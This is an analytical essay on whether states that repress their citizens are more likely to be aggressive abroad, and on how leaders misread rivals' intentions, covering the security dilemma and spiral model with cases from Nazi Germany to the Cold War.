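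Burke-White looked at the wars since 1990 and concluded that states that systematically abuse their citizens are the most likely aggressors. He concedes that there were too few wars for statistical proof and that his method can't separate the effect of repression from that of other factors, such as poverty. The way he classifies wars also favors his conclusion. He allows that states with good records may use force to protect people in abusive ones, and he counts such wars as interventions instead of aggression, though Serbs or Iraqis might classify some of them differently.

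Carpenter warns that the three pioneering studies use different, imperfect indicators of human rights. Their agreement is still mildly reassuring, since errors in one set of indicators would not necessarily appear in another. But all three cover almost exactly the same two decades, so their data include mostly the same disputes.

### How large the link is

Hummel's thesis gives more detail than the other studies, enough to estimate roughly how much an observer should learn from repression. It covers 166 countries from 1976 to 2004, or 4,482 country-years. Hummel measured repression with the Political Terror Scale, which rates political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings by the state from 1, where these almost never happen, to 5, where the whole population is at risk. Hummel then compared each score with the country's disputes in the following year.

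Each additional point of repression on a scale from 1 to 5 raised the odds that a country would start a dispute by 18 percent, with controls for type of government, civil war, number of borders, time since the last dispute and national power. The odds therefore roughly double from the bottom of the scale to the top (1.18⁴ ≈ 1.94). Whether the country was a democracy made no detectable difference once the model included repression.

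In Hummel's totals, countries with scores of 4 or 5 made up about 25 percent of the cases in which a state started a dispute, but about 11 percent of the country-years in which it did not. That gives a rough likelihood ratio of a little over 2, before any controls. Suppose an observer thinks a particular country has a 20 percent chance of starting a dispute next year, and then learns that it is among the most repressive. The odds go from 1:4 to about 1:2, and the chance rises to about 33 percent. Still, most harshly repressive governments did not start a dispute in a given year.

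National power made a bigger difference than repression. Hummel measured power by each country's share of the world's material capabilities, such as population and industrial production. In the full model's estimates, a country with 10 percent of the world's capabilities had about four and a half times the odds of starting a dispute as a country with 1 percent. Moving from the best to the worst human rights record less than doubled the odds. A realist could fairly say that anyone predicting which states will use force should look at their power first.

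Some of Hummel's results are doubtful. In the data, a country is the initiator of a dispute in 1,212 country-years and the target in only 154, although every dispute needs at least one of each. Hummel attributes the imbalance to coalitions against a single target, but most disputes in the catalog have one state on each side, so many of the labels are probably wrong. Hummel also reports that a country with the worst score became a target in the following year only once, Uganda in 1977. Yet Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978 and an American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003, and the Khmer Rouge and Saddam Hussein's government were among the most brutal of their time.

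If the labels are unreliable, the figure for involvement on either side of a dispute is safer to use. In the full model, each additional point of repression raised the odds of involvement by 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

The link between repression and disputes weakened markedly when Hummel replaced the previous year's repression score with the score from two or more years before. If repression reflected a lasting habit or type, older repression should predict disputes nearly as well as recent repression. The quick fading fits better with governments repressing when they are preparing for a fight or are already in a tense situation.

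### How far the pattern reaches

All these studies are about ordinary disputes, most of which end without a battle. A measure that mostly counts events like sending warships past a disputed island is a poor guide to whether a state will conquer a continent. Hummel also tried a separate data set of international crises, which are more serious, and there the link between repression and aggression appeared or disappeared depending on which other variables the model included.

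Great powers are a tiny part of the data, with only a handful appearing each year. Thirty years of data on China are not thirty independent cases, because its government is mostly the same from one year to the next. The scales are also crude for comparing great powers. According to Hummel, the middle score on the Political Terror Scale includes the United States, Russia and Brazil.

No state in the data came close to unchecked dominance. All of them had to consider how other states might retaliate, and after 1945 the strongest also had to consider nuclear weapons. The statistics therefore can't show whether the link between repression at home and aggression abroad would grow or shrink without these restraints. That depends on what causes the link. If rulers carry violent habits abroad, or if nobody at home can stop them, the link should hold and might get stronger, because fear of retaliation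 has been suppressing some of the aggression. If danger from abroad causes both the repression and the disputes, a state that no longer had anyone to fear might repress less and get into fewer disputes.

### Four kinds of regime

Historical cases cover a much wider range of state power than the data since the 1970s. Scholars and politicians usually pick these cases to support a conclusion, so it helps to compare dissimilar ones.

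| Regime | Conduct at home | Conduct abroad | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1933–45 | One-party rule, concentration camps, persecution of Jews that became genocide | Annexed its neighbors, then conquered most of Europe | Its ideology called for conquest from the start |
| Stalin's Soviet Union, to 1953 | Mass executions, labor camps, deportation of whole peoples | Seized weaker neighbors' land and controlled Eastern Europe, but avoided war with the United States | Fear of invasion and the wish to expand both fit its conduct |
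| Hoxha's Albania, 1944–85 | Secret police, prison camps, a ban on religion | Broke with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and China in turn, and invaded nobody | It was too small and poor to conquer anyone |
| Britain and France as colonial powers | Elections, a fairly free press, courts that protected citizens | Conquered much of Africa and Asia and held it by force | Most colonial subjects had few of the rights that citizens had |

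Albania is the usual example of a regime that was brutal at home and harmless abroad. The communist leader Enver Hoxha covered the country with concrete bunkers and let almost nobody in or out. But Albania had fewer than three million people for nearly all of his rule, and its neighbors could have defeated it easily. It would have avoided aggression abroad whether its intentions were benign or hostile, so its record is weak evidence that repressive states are peaceful.

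Stalin's record shows that repression at home and aggression abroad can peak at different times. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police shot hundreds of thousands of people, while Soviet diplomats were asking Britain and France for an alliance against Germany. In 1939, after the mass shootings had largely stopped, Stalin instead made a pact with Hitler and took eastern Poland. He expanded when he had a new opportunity, which gives some support to those who fear that repressive states will expand when they can.

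Nazi Germany seems to be the best case for a link between repression and aggression, but many European governments of the 1930s were repressive, and not all of them were aggressive. Portugal under António Salazar had a secret police and political prisoners, and it stayed neutral in the Second World War. The Nazis differed from Salazar in believing that Germans were entitled to other peoples' land. Their persecution of the Jews came from the same beliefs about race as their plan to conquer Eastern Europe. So repression is stronger evidence of aggressive intentions when it carries out a doctrine that also makes claims on foreigners than when it mainly keeps the rulers in power. This fits Kydd's list, which includes both ideology and the treatment of minorities.

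The colonial powers are the hardest case for the view that free countries are gentle abroad. Maass writes that "colonial competition and pacification fueled pervasive violence." Britain held tens of thousands of Kenyans in detention camps in the 1950s, and French soldiers tortured Algerians, while both countries held free elections. Their governments did not extend the restraint they showed voters to people who had no vote. Data sets that start in 1976 or later miss nearly all of this violence. A catalog of disputes between recognized states would leave out much of it regardless of its start date, because most of the victims did not have a state.

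Colonial rule is also one of the closest precedents for nearly unchecked power over foreigners. In parts of Africa around 1900, European armies with machine guns faced opponents who had almost no means of hurting Europe. What governments did there depended a great deal on whether they saw the people they ruled as equals, and a free constitution at home did not guarantee that they would.

Free institutions eventually made some difference. In 1959 guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death, and the colonial authorities at first blamed the deaths on drinking water. Newspapers and members of Parliament exposed the lie, and Britain soon began to close the camps. In France, intellectuals and journalists published accounts of torture in Algeria despite the censors. These exposures came only after a great many people had suffered, but nobody in the Soviet Union could have published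 anything similar about Stalin's deportations. The lack of domestic checks is therefore probably the mechanism that matters most for a very powerful state, because only its own people can resist it once foreigners no longer can.

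## How leaders and intelligence services read their rivals

Statistically, harsh repression is a modest warning about a state's conduct abroad, but officials rarely reason from statistics. They take office with opinions about the rival, read cables and newspapers, and sometimes meet its leaders. Political scientists have searched archives and run experiments to find out which evidence changes people's minds.

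### Three accounts of what observers notice

Yarhi-Milo compares three accounts of how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. According to the behavior thesis, they watch for costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country. According to the capabilities thesis, they watch the rival's armed forces and become more alarmed as those forces grow. Suppose a rival signs an arms control treaty and scraps the missiles two years later. Observers should relax at the signing if the behavior thesis is right, and when the missiles are gone if the capabilities thesis is right.

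Yarhi-Milo's own account is the selective attention thesis, which holds that different observers notice different things. Leaders trust evidence that fits their expectations and their theories about why states act. They also trust vivid evidence, which is concrete, emotionally engaging and close at hand. A long talk with the rival's leader is more vivid than a table of tank numbers, however accurate. Intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually the rival's weapons, because they can find and count them year after year.

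The selective attention thesis departs from Bayes' rule. Two people who follow the rule can start with different estimates of a rival's intentions, but a costly act that is much more likely from a benign state should make both of them more confident that the rival is benign. Under selective attention, one of them may not change their estimate at all, and the other may change theirs a lot because of a handshake.

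Yarhi-Milo tested the three accounts by reading more than 30,000 archival documents and interviewing former officials. The cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939 and the Carter and second Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. *Summary and Implications*, the last chapter of the resulting book, adds a fourth account based on the rival's military doctrine. Selective attention fits the cases best. Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish whose judgments were correct, since that would require knowing how Hitler and the Soviet leaders saw their own intentions.

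### What Chamberlain, Carter and Reagan relied on

British officials drew different conclusions from the same German acts in the 1930s. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had decided by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the status quo in Eastern Europe soon. He relied partly on domestic evidence: Hitler's writings, daily German speeches and teaching, and the militarization of German society. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Neville Chamberlain, prime minister since 1937, still thought Hitler's aims were limited.

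In September 1938, after meeting Hitler for the first time, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word." Some Cabinet members pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. The occupation was a costly act, but it also broke a promise Hitler had made to him personally.

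Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about the Soviet Union in much the same way. In early 1978, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons. Brzezinski soon concluded that Moscow had "a larger design in mind." Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were simply taking opportunities as they came. Carter grew more distrustful of the Soviets but still mostly agreed with Vance.

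The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's view of the Soviet Union. Six months earlier, he had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and believed they understood each other. Brezhnev now claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and Carter took this as an insult to his intelligence. Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its motive was mainly defensive. Soviet records that later became available mostly support Vance about the motive, because they show that Soviet leaders feared losing a friendly government on their border.

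Ronald Reagan thought that Marxist-Leninist governments made war on their neighbors as readily as on their own people, which is close to the normative transfer thesis. He also treated improvements in Soviet behavior as evidence. Beginning in 1987, he asked Gorbachev to withdraw from Afghanistan, free certain dissidents and allow more emigration and religious freedom. When people on lists he had given Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, he took it as a sign that Moscow was acting and not just talking.

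In the spring of 1988, Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. These events persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, that Soviet intentions had changed. Yarhi-Milo cites research by Mark Haas, who found that greater tolerance and respect for basic rights had not been enough to convince most American leaders. They wanted to see democratic institutions, which would also have been harder for a later Soviet leader to undo.

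Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev from four summits mattered too. The American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, recalled that Reagan and Shultz relied on their personal instincts once they began meeting Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until 1987, had much less contact with Soviet leaders, and none of Gorbachev's concessions changed his mind. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist.

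Personal impressions helped Reagan judge Gorbachev but badly misled Chamberlain about Hitler. A practiced liar may be as pleasant to meet as an honest reformer, so a pleasant meeting is often weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1. Reagan's judgment was better supported because he also had the missile treaty, the withdrawal and the reforms as evidence.

### Intelligence services and their inventories

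British military planners inferred Germany's plans from its readiness for war. The Chiefs of Staff had long assumed that Germany would not risk war with Britain until it was ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready until January 1942. Hitler invaded Poland more than two years before that.

In the late 1970s, American agencies disagreed about how strong the Soviet Union was, and those that thought it stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. Their reasoning was partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate how many weapons Moscow would build, then used those estimates to judge its intentions. An analyst who assumed hostility could therefore end up with what looked like independent evidence of it.

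The weapons counts also made the services slow to notice political change. By mid-1988, Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds about Soviet intentions, but the intelligence community did not revise its estimate of Soviet goals until about a year later. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, it issued an estimate still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

Leaders had little use for these estimates. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said that in briefings he always had to remember that Carter had "met with Brezhnev last week" and he himself had not. Turner was being polite, but he probably gave the meeting too much credit.

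Yarhi-Milo's evidence is limited because all three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Official papers also record the reasons people gave, and officials may have chosen the ones most likely to persuade their colleagues. But the disagreements are hard to explain if any sensible observer can tell what a costly act means.

### Words and actions in the Berlin crisis

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses a larger set of documents and gives a different view of what influences a government. It studies the Berlin crisis, which began in November 1958, when Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and lasted into the early 1960s. Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 declassified documents from 1958 to 1963. They used statistical learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data, to compare Soviet actions and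 statements with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve, meaning willingness to fight.

Actions influenced the White House more than words did, which supports the behavior thesis. Private statements had more influence than public ones, although in theory public threats should be more credible because they carry audience costs. Katagiri and Min found that public statements were noisier. Khrushchev's speeches were also meant for East Germans, allies and the Soviet public, so Americans had more trouble telling which parts were meant for them.

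These results are about resolve in a crisis, and long-term goals are harder to judge. A government that sees tanks moving toward a checkpoint can learn something about whether the rival will fight this month, but much less about what the rival will want in twenty years. The study also treats the White House as one observer, so it cannot show whether advisers like Brzezinski and Vance would have interpreted the same tank movements differently.

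### When reassurance divides its audience

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to study how members of the American public respond to costly reassurance. Under the agreement, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance the least, so the signals pushed Americans further apart.

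Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated skepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their general beliefs and find fault with evidence that doesn't. A distrustful person who hears that Iran has agreed to inspections might reply that it must have a secret site. Someone who already favored diplomacy has no reason to look for a flaw in the news.

Polarization alone does not prove bias, however. Suppose a signal is three times as likely to come from a benign rival as from a hostile one. A skeptic who saw a 10 percent chance that the rival was benign should raise that to 25 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent should rise to 75 percent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 50. The skeptic would be biased if they treated the signal as weaker evidence than it is.

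Either way, the people the rival most needs to convince may be those least moved by a given concession, and it may have to concede much more to persuade them than to please those who already wish it well.

### Character and circumstance

A distrustful observer often explains a rival's bad acts by its character and its good acts by its circumstances. Such an observer may see an invasion as evidence of the rival's nature, but conclude from a withdrawal only that it has run out of money. Psychologists have found that people generally tend to explain others' behavior by character and underrate their situation, but in international politics observers often do this selectively, readily noticing the situation when the behavior is welcome.

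From 1985 to 1987, American intelligence analysts attributed Gorbachev's cooperation to Soviet economic decline and fear of a shift in the military balance. A 1986 estimate named Reagan's planned missile defense program as his main motive. Jervis had described this pattern in 1968, when he wrote that governments tend to credit their own influence when another state does what they want, and to look for causes inside that state when it does not.

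Explaining away a rival's good acts can badly distort an estimate of its intentions. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that the rival is hostile, then sees it do three bad things and three good things. Each bad act doubles the odds of hostility, and each good act halves them. An observer who counts all six acts ends at 50 percent, while one who explains away the good acts ends at odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent.

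Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue in *Bad World* that people generally respond more strongly to bad news than to good, and that this bias leads states to inflate threats. Yarhi-Milo cites research suggesting that Carter's reaction to Afghanistan was distorted in another way, because he exaggerated how far the Soviet action was aimed at him personally.

Observers are sometimes right to attribute a rival's good behavior to its circumstances. The Soviet economy really was in trouble, and a weak rising state has reasons to behave well whatever it wants. But observers should apply the same standard to bad behavior, because fear can make a peaceful state act aggressively just as poverty can make a hostile state act peacefully. It also helps to decide in advance which acts would count as reassuring. Weinberger does not seem to have had any such acts in mind, since even concessions that the administration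 had sought for years left his estimate of Soviet intentions unchanged.

Officials can also make the opposite error and attribute too much of a state's behavior to its circumstances. Vance explained a full-scale invasion this way, and Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, repeatedly did the same for Hitler's actions. People seem more willing to make excuses for a state they already trust than for one they already fear.

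### How people judge states that abuse human rights

None of the evidence so far isolates the effect of repression, because real repressive states differ from other states in many ways. An experiment can change only the human rights record. In experiments published in 2020, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that people were more willing to attack a state that violated human rights. Xu, Chewning and Wang (2025), in *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are*, repeated the test with 1,000 American adults in 2022 and 4,002 in 2023.

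Participants read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. The country was a democracy, was half as strong as the United States and traded little with it. Its motives were unclear. Half of the participants read that it imprisoned or tortured some of its citizens because of their beliefs, and the other half read that it did not. Separately, half read that it had signed a military alliance with the United States. Everyone then said whether American forces should attack its nuclear sites.

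In the larger survey, the torture and imprisonment raised support for an attack by 10.6 percentage points on average. The effect was about as large for an ally as for a country with no alliance:

| Share who supported an attack | Respects human rights | Violates human rights |
|---|---|---|
| No alliance with the United States | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Ally of the United States | 33.8% | 46.4% |

When the country abused its own people, an alliance with the United States made almost no difference to participants' responses. That is odd if they were mainly estimating danger, because an alliance is direct evidence of how a country will treat the United States, while domestic torture is indirect evidence at best.

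But people can support an attack for reasons other than danger. Xu and colleagues confirmed Tomz and Weeks's finding that a bad record makes people see a country as more threatening and also changes their view of whether attacking it is moral. The 10.6 points therefore reflect both fear and moral judgment. To find out whether people overrate repression as a warning, researchers would need to ask people how likely the country was to attack and compare their answers with the historical record.

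Participants may also have filled in details that the description left out. Some may have pictured a particular region or religion when they read about torture. A similar dispute concerns democracy. Voters in democracies are far more reluctant to use force against other democracies, but Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy argue that this finding is an artifact of ignoring race. Tomz and Weeks address their claim in a recent article.

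Governments seem to be less consistent than these participants. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that states often tolerate more abuses by their strategic partners, and they mention criticism of Jimmy Carter's policy toward the Shah of Iran and Joe Biden's toward Saudi Arabia. Officials who excuse a partner's repression but treat a rival's as proof of aggression are using repression to support a judgment they have already made. Gries adds that the observer's own politics matter too. In the United States, Republicans usually take a tougher line on foreign affairs than Democrats, though there are many exceptions, so Americans who read the same report of abuses may disagree about the danger.

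### Why repression may weigh too much

Leaders notice repression because it comes with photographs, names and survivors who can describe what happened to them. A state's share of the world's population and industry predicted disputes better than repression did in Hummel's data, but it is only a figure in a table. If leaders give more weight to vivid evidence, they will tend to give repression more weight than its modest link with aggression justifies.

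Repeated reports of the same repression can lead officials to overestimate the threat from a rival. By Hummel's figures, learning of harsh repression should raise an official's estimate that a state will start a dispute from 20 to about 33 percent. If the official then reads three more reports about the same prison camps and doubles the odds each time, the estimate reaches 80 percent. The later reports may reveal much more about how badly the prisoners suffered, but they add little evidence about the state's foreign policy.

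Moral judgment adds to the problem because people easily confuse how wrong an act is with how well it predicts a government's later behavior. Someone who points out that a government's prison camps are weak evidence about its plans abroad can sound as if they are excusing the camps. But a government can impose sanctions over torture because torture is wrong, without believing that the state responsible will invade another country.

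Observers can also give repression too little weight. Chamberlain trusted his own impression of Hitler over the domestic evidence that had alarmed Vansittart years earlier, even though Nazi persecution and conquest came from the same doctrine. Intelligence services that judge intentions by counting weapons may miss such evidence because their counts leave out prison camps. They can miss domestic reform for the same reason. In 1988 American analysts still called Gorbachev's initiatives tactical, while his domestic reforms were helping to persuade Reagan that Soviet intentions had changed.

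## How worst-case assumptions can create the hostility they expect

An official who overestimates the danger from a rival can increase it, because the rival reacts to what the official does. If a government arms against its neighbor, the neighbor may well arm in return, and the first government will then believe its original fears were justified.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts states with householders. People who fear burglars can bar their windows and avoid dark streets, and only burglars have reason to object. Governments rarely have such harmless precautions available. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any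 coast and cut off any country's trade. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the British fleet did not endanger Germany as a German fleet would endanger Britain, because no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and merchant ships in any quarrel.

The dilemma is worse for states that might not survive trusting the wrong neighbor. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to reveal itself. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and feared that a revolution next door would spread, so it claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. Austria's search for safety therefore harmed its neighbors in a way that Britain's did not.

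Weapons can also make the dilemma worse. In the second half of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both put several nuclear warheads on each missile. Each did it for safety, but one missile could now threaten several of the other side's missiles on the ground. Charles Glaser argues in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that both countries would have been more secure if neither had done it. A 1972 treaty eased the dilemma by nearly banning missile defenses. Each side could still retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain from striking first.

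### One turn of a spiral

Suppose two states are both benign, but each sees only a 60 percent chance that the other is (t = 0.6). The first worries about the remaining 40 percent and adds ten divisions to its army. The second sees the divisions and must decide how much less to trust the first.

The answer depends on how often a benign state would do the same thing. If hostile states always arm and a fraction a of benign ones do, Bayes' rule gives

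new t = t × a / (t × a + (1 − t)).

An observer who thinks that benign states arm only 10 percent of the time gets 0.06/0.46, so its trust falls to about 0.13. An observer who thinks that frightened benign states arm 80 percent of the time gets 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55. In Kydd's reassurance game, where a benign state cooperates if t is at least one half, only the second observer would cooperate. Both saw the same ten divisions, but the first gave little weight to the possibility that a benign state had armed out of fear.

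If the second state makes this mistake, it will arm too. The first state knows that it meant no harm and assumes that everyone else knows it, so it sees no innocent reason for the second state to arm. Both states are benign, but each is now 87 percent sure that the other is hostile. Another round of the same reasoning raises that to about 98 or 99 percent.

Officials often assume that everyone can see their good intentions. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that a nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet guilt. Jervis notes that by the 1970s most American decision makers accepted that Moscow might at least be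 afraid of an American attack.

Trust can also fall without the observer making any mistake. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that a military buildup gives even an unbiased observer reason to be more afraid. In the example, the better observer's trust fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and a second, independent buildup would lower it to 0.49. An observer who recognizes that the other state may be arming out of fear will lose trust more slowly, but may still end up arming.

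*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes how every government could arm even though almost all of them are peaceful. Suppose that 2 percent of governments would arm whatever their rivals did. Another 5 percent would arm if they saw a 2 percent chance that their rival would, which brings the total to 7 percent. If 8 percent more would arm at a 7 percent risk, the total reaches 15 percent. With enough nervous governments at every level of risk, the total climbs to 100 percent, although 98 percent would have preferred that nobody armed. If instead none of the remaining governments would arm at a risk below 30 percent, the total stops at 7 percent.

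Nonbinding talk can help here. Very aggressive governments and relaxed ones both say they are peaceful, because both mainly want the other side not to arm. The nervous ones in between care more about not being surprised by the other side's choice, so they admit that they are inclined to arm. Each side can then better predict what the other will do, and the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero. But this works only if very aggressive governments are very rare, which is far from true when two states each see a 40 percent chance that the other is hostile.

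### The spiral model and the deterrence model

MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares two explanations Jervis gave for how governments blunder into war. In both, a government expects its policy to make a rival behave better, but the rival behaves worse.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The government's mistake | It punishes or threatens a frightened rival | It makes concessions to an ambitious rival |
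| How the rival reacts | It becomes angrier or more afraid, and fights harder for wider aims | It sees weakness, demands more, and ignores later warnings |
| Advice | Conciliate, because concessions are safer than threats | Stand firm, because threats are safer than concessions |

Following the spiral model's advice with an aggressor will strengthen the aggressor, while following the deterrence model's advice with a frightened state may turn that state into an enemy.

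Spirals also come in several kinds, which need different remedies. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, calls one kind tragedy, because nobody has made a mistake. A state knows that its precautions threaten a neighbor but has no other way to be safe. Others are blunders. Kaiser Wilhelm II believed that other countries would give way if he threatened them, and when they resisted, leaders like him concluded that they had not threatened enough. The United States made a different blunder in 1950, when its forces advanced through North Korea toward the Yalu River. It did not realize that China saw a vital interest in keeping those forces away from its border, and China entered the war. A government can correct the Kaiser's kind of mistake by learning that threatened states usually resist, and the Yalu kind by studying how its actions look to the other side, but neither remedy works on a tragic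 spiral.

### The Crowe memorandum and its critics

On January 1, 1907, Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, finished a long memorandum on Germany, which had begun building a battle fleet. In *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, Crowe (1907) presents it as a study of Germany's aims, and it is one of the clearest written examples of worst-case inference.

Crowe allowed that Germany might have no plan to supplant the British Empire and that its statesmen might be honest in denying one. He rightly pointed out that ambitious governments do not announce their designs, so the denials proved nothing either way. But he said this was "not a matter in which England can safely run any risks." He compared Germany's conduct to that of a "professional blackmailer," according to Classics of Strategy, and called for "unbending determination" in defending British rights everywhere.

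Most of Crowe's evidence was a list of colonial quarrels since 1884, in South-West Africa, the Cameroons, New Guinea, Samoa and elsewhere. He thought Germany had acted with open hostility in each of them. He conceded that Germany's wishes in the early quarrels were not seriously opposed to British policy, and that Britain had at some time refused most of the land Bismarck took. He objected to how Germany had behaved. In 1896 the Kaiser sent a telegram congratulating the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid. Crowe was sure that Berlin understood how hostile this was, because it had taken steps to protect its fleet in case the British attacked. The Germans did worry about a surprise attack on their ships like the one Britain had made on the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. Crowe treated their fear as a sign of a bad conscience, much as Acheson later did with the Soviets.

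Lord Sanderson, who had just retired as the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote a reply to Crowe's memorandum. He went through many of the same quarrels and found that Germany often had a case. Germany had come late to colonies and was touchy about being ignored. He added that a foreigner reading the British press might picture the empire as a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Crowe wrote rejoinders in the margins. When the government published the documents two decades later, The Spectator (1928) called the memorandum and this argument perhaps the most interesting things in the volume for anyone studying the underlying causes of the war.

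Sanderson's criticism of the reasoning was sound, but Crowe may still have been right about the fleet. Jervis, a critic of worst-case thinking, accepts that the German navy was directed against Britain. In 1912 the British tried conciliation, and Winston Churchill proposed that both countries stop building for a year, but Germany refused. Some German attempts at reassurance were hopeless. In a 1907 interview, for example, the Kaiser claimed the navy was meant for use against Japan, which made relations worse. Historians still disagree about whether mutual fear or German ambition did more to bring on the war. Either way, a single memorandum can't have done much to cause it.

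### The Soviet fear of attack in 1983

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of it. Officers in London counted lit windows at the Ministry of Defence and watched for blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation, so Soviet fears could grow without any new hostile act by the United States.

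Events in 1983 gave both sides more to fear. In March, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defense program. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November, shortly before new American missiles arrived in West Germany, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

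An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not really expect a war and that much of their alarm was propaganda. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and severely criticized that judgment. It thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. Historians who have worked in Soviet and East European archives disagree, and some have found little evidence that the top Soviet leaders expected an attack in November 1983.

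It is therefore uncertain how close the two sides came to war. But the analysts of 1984 only had to judge whether a government might act as the Soviets were acting out of fear alone. Reagan seems to have thought so. Days after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January 1984, he gave a noticeably milder speech about them.

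### Britain in the 1930s

Jervis explains that the lesson British officials drew from the First World War inclined them in the 1930s to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and that a fairer international system would satisfy him. The resulting policy of appeasement would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but with Hitler it "helped destroy Europe."

In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet. The British knew they could not be sure of Hitler's real strength but decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Baliga and Sjöström quote Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, explaining in 1940 how Germany had kept its enemies "in the dark" about its real goals until it had got through the risky period and was better armed than they were.

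A rough calculation helps explain why belief in Germany's good faith lasted so long. Between 1936 and 1938 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, annexed Austria and demanded the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Suppose a Germany that only wanted to unite Germans and undo the peace treaty was 80 percent as likely to do each of these things as a Germany bent on conquest. Each act then multiplies the odds that Germany was bent on conquest by only 1.25, so an observer who began at 1 to 4 would reach about 1 to 2 after all three. But a Germany with only those limited aims had no use for the Czech lands, which Germany occupied in March 1939. If it was a fiftieth as likely to occupy them as a Germany bent on conquest, the odds jump to about 24 to 1.

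By that time Germany had also acquired Czechoslovakia's border fortifications and arms factories. Waiting for decisive evidence had let Germany make these gains, which is why relying on the spiral model is dangerous when concessions can strengthen a rival.

The failure of appeasement may be weaker evidence against allowing for an adversary's fear than it looks. Britain was rearming while it negotiated, and its leaders gave way partly because they felt too weak to fight. Officials such as Vansittart had judged Hitler correctly from his ideology years earlier, so allowing for German fear was not the only mistake. France saw Germany as a threat throughout, and in the early 1920s it had been the more belligerent of the two allies. Jervis suggests that this may have brought France an unnecessary conflict.

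### Telling a frightened rival from an aggressive one

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, is pessimistic about identifying a security dilemma from behavior alone, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If behavior were enough, governments would recognize their security dilemmas and deal with them. He looks instead to archives, which should show that two states in a security dilemma were deeply afraid of each other in private, regretted the quarrel, welcomed ways to calm it, and passed up chances to expand unless they thought their own safety required it.

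A government can't wait for the archives to open, but it can ask much the same questions. One is whether the rival takes gains that it thinks are easy and that do nothing for its safety. Western leaders read North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems clear that he agreed to it only because he was convinced the Americans would not fight.

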